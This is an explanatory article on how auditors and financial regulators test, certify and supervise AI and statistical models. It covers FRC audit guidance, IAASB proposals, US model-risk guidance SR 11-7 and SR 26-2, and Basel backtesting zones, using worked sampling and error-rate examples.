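Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, severe errors. To rule out an error rate of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, an auditor needs 29,956 cases without an error, and the manufacturer's 80,000 invoices could still contain seven such errors. That may be acceptable if each error costs $50, but not if one of them pays a supplier $2 million twice. Under *AS 2315*, auditors who check account balances directly should individually examine the items for which they cannot accept the risk of sampling. They can do this for large invoices because they know the amounts in advance, but it works less well when the model can turn an ordinary invoice into a large payment by misreading a decimal point.

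An annual average can hide drift, a change in the system's behaviour over time. If a model is wrong 1% of the time for eleven months and 20% of the time after an update in December, its error rate for the year is about 2.6%, assuming equal monthly volumes. That is below a 5% limit, and a random sample of 59 would include only about five decisions from December. An auditor needs a full sample from each version to reach a conclusion about it. GAO asks for separate samples from offices whose controls differ too much to count as one system, and the same reasoning seems to apply to model versions.

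The calculations also assume that the reviewer can recognise an error. If the reviewer overlooks one error in five, ruling out a 5% error rate takes 74 cases with no errors found instead of 59. Sometimes there is no agreed answer to compare with. Three people who had not written the materials judged 40 of Yao and colleagues' close calls using the written policy, which did not directly settle 35 of the cases. The three still reached a consensus to approve or refuse on 39 of the 40, but a different panel might have chosen differently, which would change the model's measured error rate. For such cases, the auditor can more safely measure how often a decision breaks a clear rule, or how often the model treats nearly identical applicants differently.

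The PCAOB lets auditors decide what error rate is tolerable. *AS 2315* suggests that 5% or less might be reasonable when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests also support the conclusion. Bank supervisors set the thresholds themselves for backtesting, which compares a model's past forecasts with what happened. At the manufacturer, a 5% error rate would mean 4,000 wrong matches a year, many of which staff could correct later. At the bank, it would mean one wrong decision in twenty, and a business that the bank wrongly refused may never find out.

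## When may an auditor rely on the output of an AI tool?

Audit firms also use language models in their own work, for example to summarise a client's contracts or to choose which ones an auditor should read. Like their clients, they may get a different answer from the same tool tomorrow, and they usually can't examine how a rented model reached its answer. Standard-setters have issued principles and guidance in response but have not set a minimum accuracy.

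The most detailed response is the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). It was the first of its kind from any audit regulator, according to *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The publication list in the FRC's *AI in Audit* shows that it came nine months after guidance on using AI to examine accounting entries and on documenting such tools. The 2026 guidance is for the central teams that build a firm's tools and write its methodology, the instructions its auditors follow.

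### How a tool can damage an audit

The FRC distinguishes three risks: deficient output, misuse of output, and a methodology that doesn't comply with auditing standards.

The FRC counts an output as deficient if it contains invented facts, omits important ones, distorts their meaning, contains poor reasoning or contradicts earlier outputs "without justification". An unexplained change on a second run is therefore a deficiency, but it does not rule the tool out. The FRC suggests having a model attempt a task several times, then having a person or a model pick the best attempt or combine them. This reduces the effect of chance, but all the attempts may share the same error. Using different models helps more, because their biases differ.

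Some deficiencies come from the instructions given to the tool. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool compares each of a company's controls with set criteria and then combines the results. It isn't instructed to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so it may rate the controls as a whole too highly.

Misuse happens when the output is correct but the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a tool may correctly find and summarise every lease in a set of contracts. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the entire contracts may miss an obligation unrelated to leases.

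Even if the tool works and the auditors use it as instructed, a flawed methodology can also lead to a poor audit. For instance, the firm may have overestimated how much the tool's output proves.

### Certifying a tool for one use

The FRC lists four kinds of remedy for deficient output: the tool's design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. Firms can do less of one if they do more of another. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. But if auditors write their own prompts, central tests are a weaker guide to how the tool will perform for them, and they may need to check its output more closely.

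Certification is a firm's internal approval of a tool. The UK's quality management standard requires firms to have systems that give reasonable assurance that their audits follow professional standards. The FRC observes that firms often certify tools for this reason. In its guidance, the FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for one use at a time. A firm that has certified a tool for summarising board minutes would need to certify it again before auditors used it to review contracts, though some of the tests may count towards both certifications.

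To certify a tool, the firm may examine its inputs, how its parts work together, and its output. The firm can check the formulas in a conventional program, but it usually can't obtain a rented model's training data, and the vendor may not reveal the internal logic. The FRC does not forbid such models, but accepts that tests of the output may then "carry greater weight". The firm might test typical cases, unusual ones, and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. The FRC also recommends varied tests, since it is hard to predict where an opaque tool will fail.

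The firm decides how many faults to accept. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who was in the working group that contributed to the guidance, told ICAEW that no firm can guarantee the right output every time because the possible inputs are too varied. For data analysis, he recommends building a rules-based tool to work alongside the AI.

A certification can also go out of date. The FRC suggests that a firm may want to recertify a tool after an update that materially alters its performance, when auditors want to use it for something materially different, when faults appear, when standards change, or after some time, though the FRC sets no interval. The condition about updates is hard to apply because a firm can't know whether an update altered the tool's performance until it tests the new version. The FRC separately recommends that firms control updates and monitor the quality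 and consistency of the output. A firm could do this monitoring by running the same fifty sets of minutes through the tool every month and comparing the faults.

### The board-minutes example

The FRC works through an example in which an imaginary firm builds a tool to summarise board minutes. Auditors read minutes to learn about a company and to identify where its accounts might be wrong. Suppose the manufacturer's board discussed a customer's threat to sue in March, and returned to it briefly in June and October.

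The tool first divides the minutes into passages and labels each one. The model then summarises each meeting separately, searches all the meetings for themes that emerge only over the whole period, such as the growing dispute, and merges the results. Splitting the work leaves less for the model to handle at once. In the prompts, specialists instruct the model to include a matter when in doubt, to add nothing that isn't in the minutes, and to cite the passage behind each part of the summary. An auditor who wants to change a prompt can consult a central team.

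The firm tests the tool on minutes from organisations of different sizes and sectors, and rewrites the prompts where it finds faults. The firm does not require perfect accuracy, but its methodology requires the auditor to read the minutes as well as the tool's summary, and to look more closely at the cited passages when the summary is surprising or affects the risk assessment.

The citations make it easy to catch an invented lawsuit, or a real one that the summary plays down. They don't help with omissions, because a lawsuit missing from the summary has no citation to follow. The auditor would notice it only by reading the minutes. The firm considered whether a more complex tool could make this reading unnecessary, but was too unsure whether current models could produce consistently good summaries.

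The auditor in this example therefore relies on the tool very little, using its summary only to decide where to look in the minutes, which remain the evidence. Even this is risky, because someone who has just read a fluent summary may skim the minutes for whatever it mentions. The tendency to trust a machine's output is called automation bias. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, was disappointed that the FRC had "buried" the subject in one paragraph, though the FRC does mention it in passing elsewhere.

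The auditor notes in the audit file that they used the tool and how its output affected their further work and conclusions. The firm keeps the remaining documentation centrally. The example does not require the firm to be able to reproduce the summary.

### Weaker evidence about every item

In the FRC's other example, the auditor relies on the tool much more. Auditors who check revenue often read a sample of contracts. Here, a model searches every contract for terms that may signal trouble, such as refunds or contingent payments, and evaluates the less clear-cut ones. A conventional program turns the findings into a risk score, and the auditor examines the contracts above a threshold. Nobody reviews the model's classifications contract by contract, so the FRC reasons that the tool's performance in tests is "a good proxy" for its performance in use. That is true only if the client's contracts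 resemble the ones in the tests.

A tool that reads every document can find problems that a sample would miss, even if it often makes mistakes. Suppose a client has 10,000 contracts and has recorded revenue wrongly on 20 of them. An auditor who reads 60 at random has an 11% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Suppose a tool reads all 10,000, correctly flags a wrong one 70% of the time, and raises a false alarm on 3% of the others. On average it flags 14 of the 20, along with about 300 sound contracts. Fewer than one in twenty flags is correct, so a single flag proves little. But an auditor who checks all the flagged contracts will find far more errors than one who reads 60 at random.

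The FRC allows a firm to tolerate more deficient output if the expected audit risk is still lower than with the alternatives. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor approves materially wrong accounts.

Whether the risk is lower depends on why the tool misses errors. If its misses are independent, it will almost certainly flag at least one of the 20 contracts. But if all 20 contain the same unfamiliar clause, it may overlook them all, while the random sample's chance of doing so stays at 11%. That 11% applies to any error the auditor would recognise when reading the contract, whereas the tool's 70% applies only to errors like those in the tests.

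This helps to explain the FRC's warning that it may be impossible to compare numerically how persuasive such outputs are. But the warning also weakens the FRC's argument for tolerating a faultier tool, because a firm must compare two levels of audit risk to use that argument. The FRC leaves this comparison to professional judgement, provided the methodology does not overstate how persuasive the output is. A firm could get better evidence by also reading a small random sample of the contracts the tool did not flag. The FRC's example only asks auditors to stay alert for signs of risk in those contracts while they examine the others, though it allows for further procedures on the same revenue.

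### The international proposals

The FRC's guidance explains how firms can meet existing standards. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing standards that many countries adopt, and in August 2026 it proposed new versions of three of them (IAASB, 2026). These cover audit evidence (ISA 500), how auditors respond to risks (ISA 330), and analytical procedures, in which auditors compare a company's figures with what they would expect (ISA 520).

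The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarises proposed changes that would require auditors to "evaluate" the relevance and reliability of information, rather than "consider" them as they do now. Auditors would also have to obtain evidence about reliability, for example by testing the controls over the information. The draft lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would choose the attributes that matter for the purpose of each procedure instead of checking all five every time.

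For the manufacturer's minutes, completeness might mean that the company handed over the minutes of every meeting, since even a perfect summary can't make up for missing minutes. Absence of bias might mean that the secretary did not soften the account of the dispute.

The draft of ISA 330 could make auditors more dependent on their clients' systems. Auditors must now check amounts directly in every material area, even where they see little risk. The IAASB proposes to remove this rule. Outside higher-risk areas, auditors could then rely on tests of controls alone if the controls reduce the risk far enough. One such control might be a language model that matches invoices. Auditors could test an automated control just once because it worked consistently, and the draft includes guidance on how emerging technologies may affect that consistency.

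The IAASB is accepting comments until December 15, 2026. The IAASB (2026) aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027. They would take effect at least 18 months after approval, so they would first apply to financial periods that begin in about mid-2029.

Guidance on AI tools is arriving sooner. The IAASB published the first guide in its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* in November 2026. It explains what an AI tool is, the stages of its life cycle, who in a firm is responsible for the tool's quality, and how to assess the risks. In 2027, the IAASB plans to publish further guides on quality management before deployment, use in audits, and later monitoring. None of the guides in the series will add requirements.

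### The dispute over paragraph .10A

A well-tested tool can still reach a wrong conclusion from a falsified document. Suppose the manufacturer receives supplier invoices by email and passes the files to its auditor. If an employee has changed an amount, the auditor's tool will read the changed amount correctly but may reach a wrong conclusion about what the supplier charged.

In June 2024 the PCAOB added paragraph .10A to its evidence standard. It covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to the auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The auditor must also test whether the company modified the information, or test the company's controls over it.

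The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents the auditors of US public companies, objected that the paragraph "lacks sufficient clarity for successful implementation". It feared high costs with little benefit and asked for a one-year delay. When the Securities and Exchange Commission approved the change in 2024, it understood that auditors could adjust their tests to the risk, but encouraged the PCAOB to provide guidance on this. Nearly a year later, the PCAOB had not issued any.

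The PCAOB responded in September 2025 with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). The statement kept the original start date, fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. But it lets auditors skip the separate tests if they conclude there is no more than a "remote possibility" that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable for the audit. They must base this conclusion on the risk, the importance of the information and the results of other procedures. The PCAOB promised that its inspectors would not treat the missing tests as a violation in such cases. In October, its staff published *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), which are not rules.

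The statement resolves much of the complaint about cost, but it replaces a fairly definite duty to test with a judgement about what is remote. An inspector who finds no test of the supplier invoices now has to show that the auditor's judgement was unreasonable. The auditor's reasoning should at least be in the file, because the PCAOB's documentation standard still applies.

### What an inspector could enforce

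The FRC's guidance raises the same difficulty on a larger scale because it leaves the definition of a use, the tolerance for faults and the extent of review to professional judgement. Two firms could certify the same tool for the same use with different tolerances, and an inspector would have no figure to show that either was wrong. The inspector would have to argue from broad requirements, such as the one for sufficient appropriate evidence, that a firm's judgement was unreasonable.

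An inspector could easily establish some failures, such as a firm using a tool on contracts after certifying it only for meeting minutes, or an auditor skipping minutes that the firm's methodology required them to read. But these are breaches of the firm's own rules, so a firm with lax rules is harder to catch than one that breaks strict ones. The IAASB has also decided against specific documentation requirements in the new ISA 500, so inspectors would have to rely on the general duty to document an audit.

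The IAASB argues that principles will last longer than rules about particular technologies, because technologies change quickly. In its report on roundtables, the IAASB (2026) adds that it can update non-binding guidance as practice evolves and make it suitable for firms of all sizes. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream* states a "working hypothesis" that the existing quality standards, with some extra support, can handle the risks of AI.

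Another good reason not to set one accuracy figure for all tools is that the harm depends on which errors the tool makes, as with the manufacturer's payments.

Relying on judgement is harder for small firms. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, points out that they depend heavily on outside providers and don't have the teams of specialists that the FRC describes. Clark adds that most AI tools in audit are features of existing products, and would have liked more advice on what to ask vendors.

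There is also little evidence of how well firms exercise this judgement. IFIAR (2026), the international forum of audit regulators, published a report on technology in audits but cautions that it does not comprehensively assess how effective the tools are. The FRC planned a review of generative AI for late 2026, which could compare what firms certified with how their auditors use it.

Regulators could make judgement easier to inspect by requiring firms to set their own limits in advance. The IAASB's draft of ISA 520 would do something similar for analytical procedures, by requiring the auditor to set a threshold for the differences they will accept without investigation. The draft caps this threshold at performance materiality, an amount that the auditor sets below the level at which errors matter to readers of the financial statements. In the board-minutes example, by contrast, the results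 of initial testing influence how closely auditors will review the summaries, which in turn affects how many faults the firm will tolerate. That is sensible while the firm is still developing the tool. But for the final certification, the firm should test the tool on new minutes against a limit it wrote down beforehand, so that it cannot set the limit at whatever the tool achieved.

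## How do bank supervisors judge a model that is expected to be wrong sometimes?

A bank's credit model might estimate that 3% of a group of small businesses will default within a year. If a bakery in that group defaults, the estimate may still be right, since it didn't identify which businesses would fail. Because one loan can't show whether the model is sound, bank supervisors look at how the bank built, tested and questioned it, and compare many of its estimates with what happened. For models of trading risk, they have also set in advance how many misses they will accept.

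US supervisors set out their general approach in SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter titled *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2011), and in the guidance attached to it. The Federal Reserve wrote the attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It states that "models are never perfect." The letter says that banks and supervisors should both use the guidance to assess how well a bank manages its models.

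The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be qualitative or based on an expert's opinion, as long as the output was quantitative. A conventional credit score clearly qualifies, but a language model that reads the bakery's file and returns "approve" is harder to classify, because "approve" is not a number. The agencies put more qualitative tools outside the guidance, though they still wanted banks to control them rigorously. So it was already unclear whether the guidance covered language models before anyone excluded them by name.

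The main principle of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus rises with the number of loans has little incentive to find faults, and a reviewer has no influence if the lending department can ignore the faults they find. The agencies suggested looking for cases in which a bank changed a model, or restricted its use, because of a review. An examiner can check for these in the bank's files without running the model. The agencies also warned against relying on complaints from the model's users, who are less likely to object to an error that benefits them.

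### Three parts of a validation

Model validation checks whether a model performs as expected and identifies its limits. SR 11-7 divides validation into three parts.

To judge whether the model's design is conceptually sound, the reviewers read the evidence behind the choice of method, variables and data, and compare the model with alternatives. Where appropriate, they also do a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see how the output changes. If an extra $100 of monthly income moved the bakery's estimated chance of default from 3% to 9%, the model would probably be unstable.

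Through ongoing monitoring, the bank checks that the model still works after it is put into use. The bank verifies the model's data feeds, restricts who can alter the code, and logs every change. It compares the model's results with those of other models, which the agencies call benchmarking. It also records overrides, cases where staff set aside the model's output. If overrides are frequent, or if they consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

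Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with real events, and backtesting is one form of it. The bank must test the model on a period it did not use to build it, because a model can fit old data well and still forecast badly. Suppose the bank has 2,000 borrowers with an estimated default rate of 3%, so it expects 60 defaults. If defaults were independent, the number would usually fall between about 45 and 75 by chance. Seventy defaults would then be no reason to reject the model, but 95 would be. A recession hurts many businesses at once, however, so defaults aren't independent and the reasonable range is wider.

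The agencies told banks to investigate results outside the expected range and find out whether they came from a missing factor, another mistake in the model, or chance. They said the purpose of backtesting is "to test the model, not individual forecast values". This would do little for a business that the bank wrongly refused, but it is a workable way to judge a model that is expected to be wrong sometimes.

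A loan may take years to default, so the agencies asked for "early warning" measures. For the bakery, these might include late payments in the first few months. These measures supplement the long backtest.

### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's covering letter is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is much shorter and less demanding.

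| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | A "complex" one; excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Periodic review | At least once a year for each model | Timing depends on the model and its use |
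| Reviewers | Generally people with no part in developing or using the model | Experts with "sufficient independence"; the rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisation |
| Bought-in models | Obtain the vendor's evidence and test results; plan for the model's withdrawal | Understand, validate and monitor the model; no mention of a plan for its withdrawal |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for a newcomer to understand the model | "Adequate", with no stated level of detail |

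In the revised passage on conceptual soundness, the agencies accept that theory may be hard to check and write that, for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking "may be more practical". This concession is sensible, because a machine-learning model that combines a thousand facts about each borrower may have no economic theory for a reviewer to examine. Interpretability measures estimate which inputs drive a model's output, but Zhou and colleagues found that one program for explaining credit scores could name different main reasons when they ran it again. A benchmark model built from similar data may also share the original's mistakes. The 2011 guidance included a warning that a close match between the two could give a bank "a false degree of comfort", but the agencies left it out of the new text, along with sensitivity analysis.

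The passage on documentation shrank the most. In 2011 the agencies wrote that without adequate documentation, model risk management "will be ineffective". They wanted enough detail for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. This resembles the rule that an experienced auditor who is new to an engagement must be able to understand the audit file. The 2026 text has only two sentences on documentation, which describe it as helpful for keeping operations going, tracking recommendations and fixing models.

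The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In 2011 they repeatedly wrote that banks "should" do something, whereas the new text mostly describes what "sound practice" involves and uses "should" only once, in a footnote about generative AI.

Supervisors can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing models poorly. But an examiner who finds that a bank never backtested its credit model can no longer object just because the bank did not follow the guidance. The examiner has to connect the missing test to a danger for the bank, which is difficult while borrowers are still repaying. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency also withdrew its more detailed handbook on examining model risk and its 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models on the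 same day.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

### Neither text asks for a past output again

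Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 calls for a bank to reproduce a past output. Neither requires a bank to show regulators identical decisions for identical customers, although Khatchadourian and Franco wrote that a bank must do so.

A few passages in the 2011 guidance come close to requiring replay. The bank had to log code changes so that they could be audited, which would help anyone trying to restore an old version. Internal auditors had to check records of how the bank used and validated its models. And when a bank adjusted a model, it was supposed to test the forecasts of the old and new versions side by side. This involves running an old model, but the bank judges both versions by how close their forecasts come to real outcomes, so the old version doesn't need to reproduce its earlier figures.

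The agencies didn't ask for replay in 2011, probably in part because they took it for granted. A conventional credit scorecard adds up points, so anyone with the same file and the same scorecard gets the same total. A supervisor who found that a scorecard gave the same file 640 points on Monday and 590 on Tuesday would have called it broken, and the agencies did ask banks to show that their models were "robust and stable". But the guidance also covered models that rely on expert judgement, and no expert can be relied on to give the same opinion twice. Many banks also already used trading-risk models that simulate thousands of random market movements, so a second run with new random numbers gives a slightly different figure. For such models, the agencies wanted banks to understand the uncertainty and allow for it, for instance by reporting a range of outputs instead of one number.

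To apply that advice to the language model that reads the bakery's application, a bank could report the share of runs that end in approval.

### What governs the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out

SR 26-2 does not cover that language model. In the footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." Agentic AI carries out a task through a series of actions, such as requesting a document and then issuing a payment. Other forms of AI, including a conventional machine-learning credit score, remain covered. For the excluded systems, the agencies write that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine suitable controls.

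American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. The criticism is fair, but excluding language models from SR 26-2 had less effect than it seems. The guidance creates no enforceable duty even for the models it covers, so including language models would not have created one either. Banks and examiners do lack a common description of good practice to refer to. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

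In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

The first detailed federal text followed on November 4. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework (OCC, 2026) applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the model guidance already covers other AI systems. Its sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring, and documentation and auditability.

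The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The bakery's bank might need fairly light controls for a language model that summarises the application for a loan officer. If the same model refused applicants without human review, the bank would have reason to test it more and to have someone independent do the testing.

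The framework also allows for output that varies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its work on a system to that system's "non-determinism", among other things. It may also base its performance limits on the variability it expects, and monitor for rare events that could cause serious harm as well as for average performance. For example, a bank that expects its model to change 2% of loan verdicts on a rerun could set an alarm at 4%, though it would have to get the 2% figure from its own tests.

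However, the framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank that knows what its examiner may ask will probably prepare answers anyway. If it has none, the examiner again has to rely on a law or on the general duty to operate safely. Those laws, including the one that entitles borrowers to know why they were refused, apply whatever technology the bank uses.

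State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published a separate set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for state examiners, which Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

### A backtest with a fixed number of errors

Bank supervisors have used a much more exact standard for trading risk since the 1990s. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards that countries adopt into their own rules, published it in 1996. The standard applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Capital here means the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything.

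The models estimate value at risk, a loss the bank should rarely exceed. Suppose that on Monday evening the bank's model gives a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level. If the model is right, the bank has a 1% chance of losing more than that on Tuesday. Any loss above $10 million, such as $12 million, counts as an exception.

The bank counts its exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model produces an average of 2.5 exceptions in that time. The Committee set a green zone of zero to four exceptions, a yellow zone of five to nine, and a red zone of ten or more.

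The bank keeps the forecast its model made on Monday and compares it with the profit or loss recorded for Tuesday. This doesn't require rerunning the model or recreating Tuesday's market, so it makes no difference whether a second run would have given $10.1 million. But the bank must record the forecast before the result is known and be unable to alter it afterwards.

The zones follow from the binomial calculation that auditors use for samples. If each day independently has a 1% chance of an exception, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

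P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding the results for zero to four gives 89.2%, so a correct model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. The same calculation with a 2% or 3% chance per day shows how the test treats models that understate risk.

| True share of days within the forecast | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
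|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A model with 98% coverage is wrong twice as often as the bank claims, yet it still stays green about 44% of the time, so a green result is weak evidence that a model is correct. A correct model would get a red result only about once in 4,000 tests, which makes red strong evidence that a model is incorrect.

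The Committee set the boundaries using the probability that a correct model produces a given number of exceptions or fewer. The yellow zone begins at five exceptions, the first number for which this probability reaches 95% (it is 95.9%). About one in nine correct models gets a yellow result, rather than one in twenty, because the 95.9% includes models with exactly five exceptions, which are already in the yellow zone.

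A longer test would separate good and bad models better. Over 1,000 trading days, a limit of 14 exceptions would fail a correct model about 8% of the time and pass a model with 98% coverage about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, during which the bank would change its model and its trading, so the result would describe a mixture of models, some no longer in use.

### What the zones trigger

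The Committee dealt with the weak evidence by making the penalty gradual. Under the 1996 rules, a bank in the green zone multiplies its average value at risk, recalculated for a ten-day period, by at least three to find the capital it needs. In the yellow zone the multiplier rises with each exception, from 3.4 for five to 3.85 for nine, and in the red zone it is 4. If that average is $50 million, the bank needs $150 million of capital in the green zone, $182.5 million with seven exceptions (a multiplier of 3.65), and $200 million in the red zone.

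In the yellow zone, the supervisor can also consider whether the exceptions came from faulty data, a weakness in the model, trades made during the day, or bad luck in an unusual market. But the Committee put the burden of proof on the bank to show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes that the model is at fault, raises the multiplier and starts an investigation, and may forbid the bank to use the model.

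This is stricter than anything in the guidance on generative AI. The limit is a number set before the test, and a bank that exceeds it has to hold more capital unless it persuades its supervisor otherwise. An examiner of a language model may have to show that the limit the bank chose for itself was unreasonable.

However, the test doesn't measure the size of each exception, so a loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million count the same. A bank can also stay in the green zone by making its forecasts too pessimistic. This raises the capital it must hold, which limits the temptation, but a year with no exceptions still doesn't prove that the model is good.

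The calculation also assumes that exceptions are independent, which they are not in a crisis. When markets fell in early 2020, banks could have several exceptions within weeks. EU lawmakers then let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from defects in the model. This was reasonable, since a higher multiplier would have required banks to hold more capital during the crisis. But someone then had to judge what had caused each exception, and using a fixed number was supposed to make such judgments less necessary.

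The Committee has since revised its rules for trading risk and kept the zones. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2 and applies to expected shortfall, an average of the worst losses. This partly addresses the complaint that value at risk does not measure the size of those losses, though the backtest still uses value at risk. Each trading desk also faces its own test, and loses permission to use the bank's model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at 97.5%. These limits are generous, since a correct model would average 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions a year.

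Countries are adopting the revised rules at different speeds. Canada has applied them since early 2024. The EU twice postponed its version, the second time to January 2027, and the UK scheduled the part on banks' own models for January 2028. The US has kept the older multipliers of 3 to 4, which its regulators first proposed to replace in 2023.

### Could a language model face the same test?

The same test could work for the manufacturer's invoice matching. Suppose a vendor promises that its model is right on 99% of invoices, and the manufacturer checks 250 random decisions. The probabilities in the table apply unchanged. The manufacturer might accept the promise if it finds four errors or fewer, but a model that is right only 98% of the time would pass almost as often as it failed. Over 80,000 invoices a year, that model would make 800 more wrong matches than the vendor promised. The manufacturer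 can tell the two models apart more reliably by checking 1,000 invoices instead of 250, while a trading bank would have to wait for more days to pass.

Backtesting suits lending less well than trading. A trading model makes a forecast every day, and the bank can check it the next day. If a language model returns only "approve", a later default can't be counted as an exception, because some sound loans also default. The bank could ask for an estimated probability of default and backtest that, but the provider may have replaced the model several times before the repayment figures arrive. Those figures also leave out refused applicants, so the bank has to check refusals against its lending policy. This tests whether the model follows the policy, but not whether the policy is any good.

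### Rules in the UK, Canada and Singapore

Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied its statement on model risk, SS1/23, to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model is much like the American one but also covers qualitative outputs. A language model that answers "approve" can therefore count as a model, and the statement does not exclude generative AI. If it does count, the bank would have to list it, classify its risk and have it independently validated.

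Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, published a new version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025. The new version's definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, and requires only that a model "generate results", which can include text. It covers insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions as well as banks. It takes effect in May 2027, and until then banks follow a 2017 version.

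Singapore's central bank and financial supervisor, MAS, wrote about AI separately. In 2024 it published a review of how selected banks manage AI models, which also discussed generative AI. The banks were using generative AI mostly to assist staff. In November 2025 MAS consulted on draft guidelines that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents and would apply to all financial institutions. The draft would give institutions a year to adapt after the final version is issued.

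The bakery's bank would therefore face different requirements for the same system in different countries. In the UK, if the bank were large enough to have its own capital models, its existing procedures for model risk would apply to the system. In Canada, they would apply fully from May 2027. In the US, the system falls outside the model guidance, and an OCC examiner might review it using a framework that the bank isn't required to follow. Including language models in a general rule also has a disadvantage, because the rule may require things that nobody can do with them.

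The PRA's passage on documentation comes nearer to replay than anything in SR 11-7 or SR 26-2. The PRA expects a bank's records to let an independent expert understand the model and replicate its parameter estimates and results. For a credit scorecard, the expert would take the bank's data, recalculate the weights and see whether they match. This expectation covers how the model was developed, so it doesn't require anyone to repeat the decision on a single applicant such as a bakery. With a rented language model, the expert can't replicate even the parameter estimates, because the provider has not released the training data and the expert couldn't afford to repeat the training. The bank can document only its own part, such as the prompt, the tests and the limits it set, and the PRA would have to decide whether that is enough.

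## How do market regulators check a trading algorithm after the market has moved on?

A bank can give its language model the bakery's application again next month and compare the two answers, but rerunning a trading algorithm on recorded data leaves out part of what happened, because the market reacts to what the algorithm does.

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to sell 100,000 shares, and the broker's algorithm splits the sale into small orders over the day. The price falls, and the fund complains that the algorithm sold too fast. The broker can rerun the algorithm on that day's stored prices and orders. If the code is the same and uses no randomness, it will send the same orders, which confirms the record. But the fund wants to know what would have happened if the algorithm had sold more slowly. Say it sold 5,000 shares at 10:00, and buyers lowered their bids from $20.00 to $19.90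 in response. When a slower version sells only 1,000 shares in the rerun, the recorded price still drops to $19.90. The slower version then reacts to a fall it might not have caused, and the rerun becomes less and less realistic.

The broker can add a model of how other traders would have responded. But those traders use algorithms the broker has never seen, so the answer depends on the broker's guesses about those algorithms.

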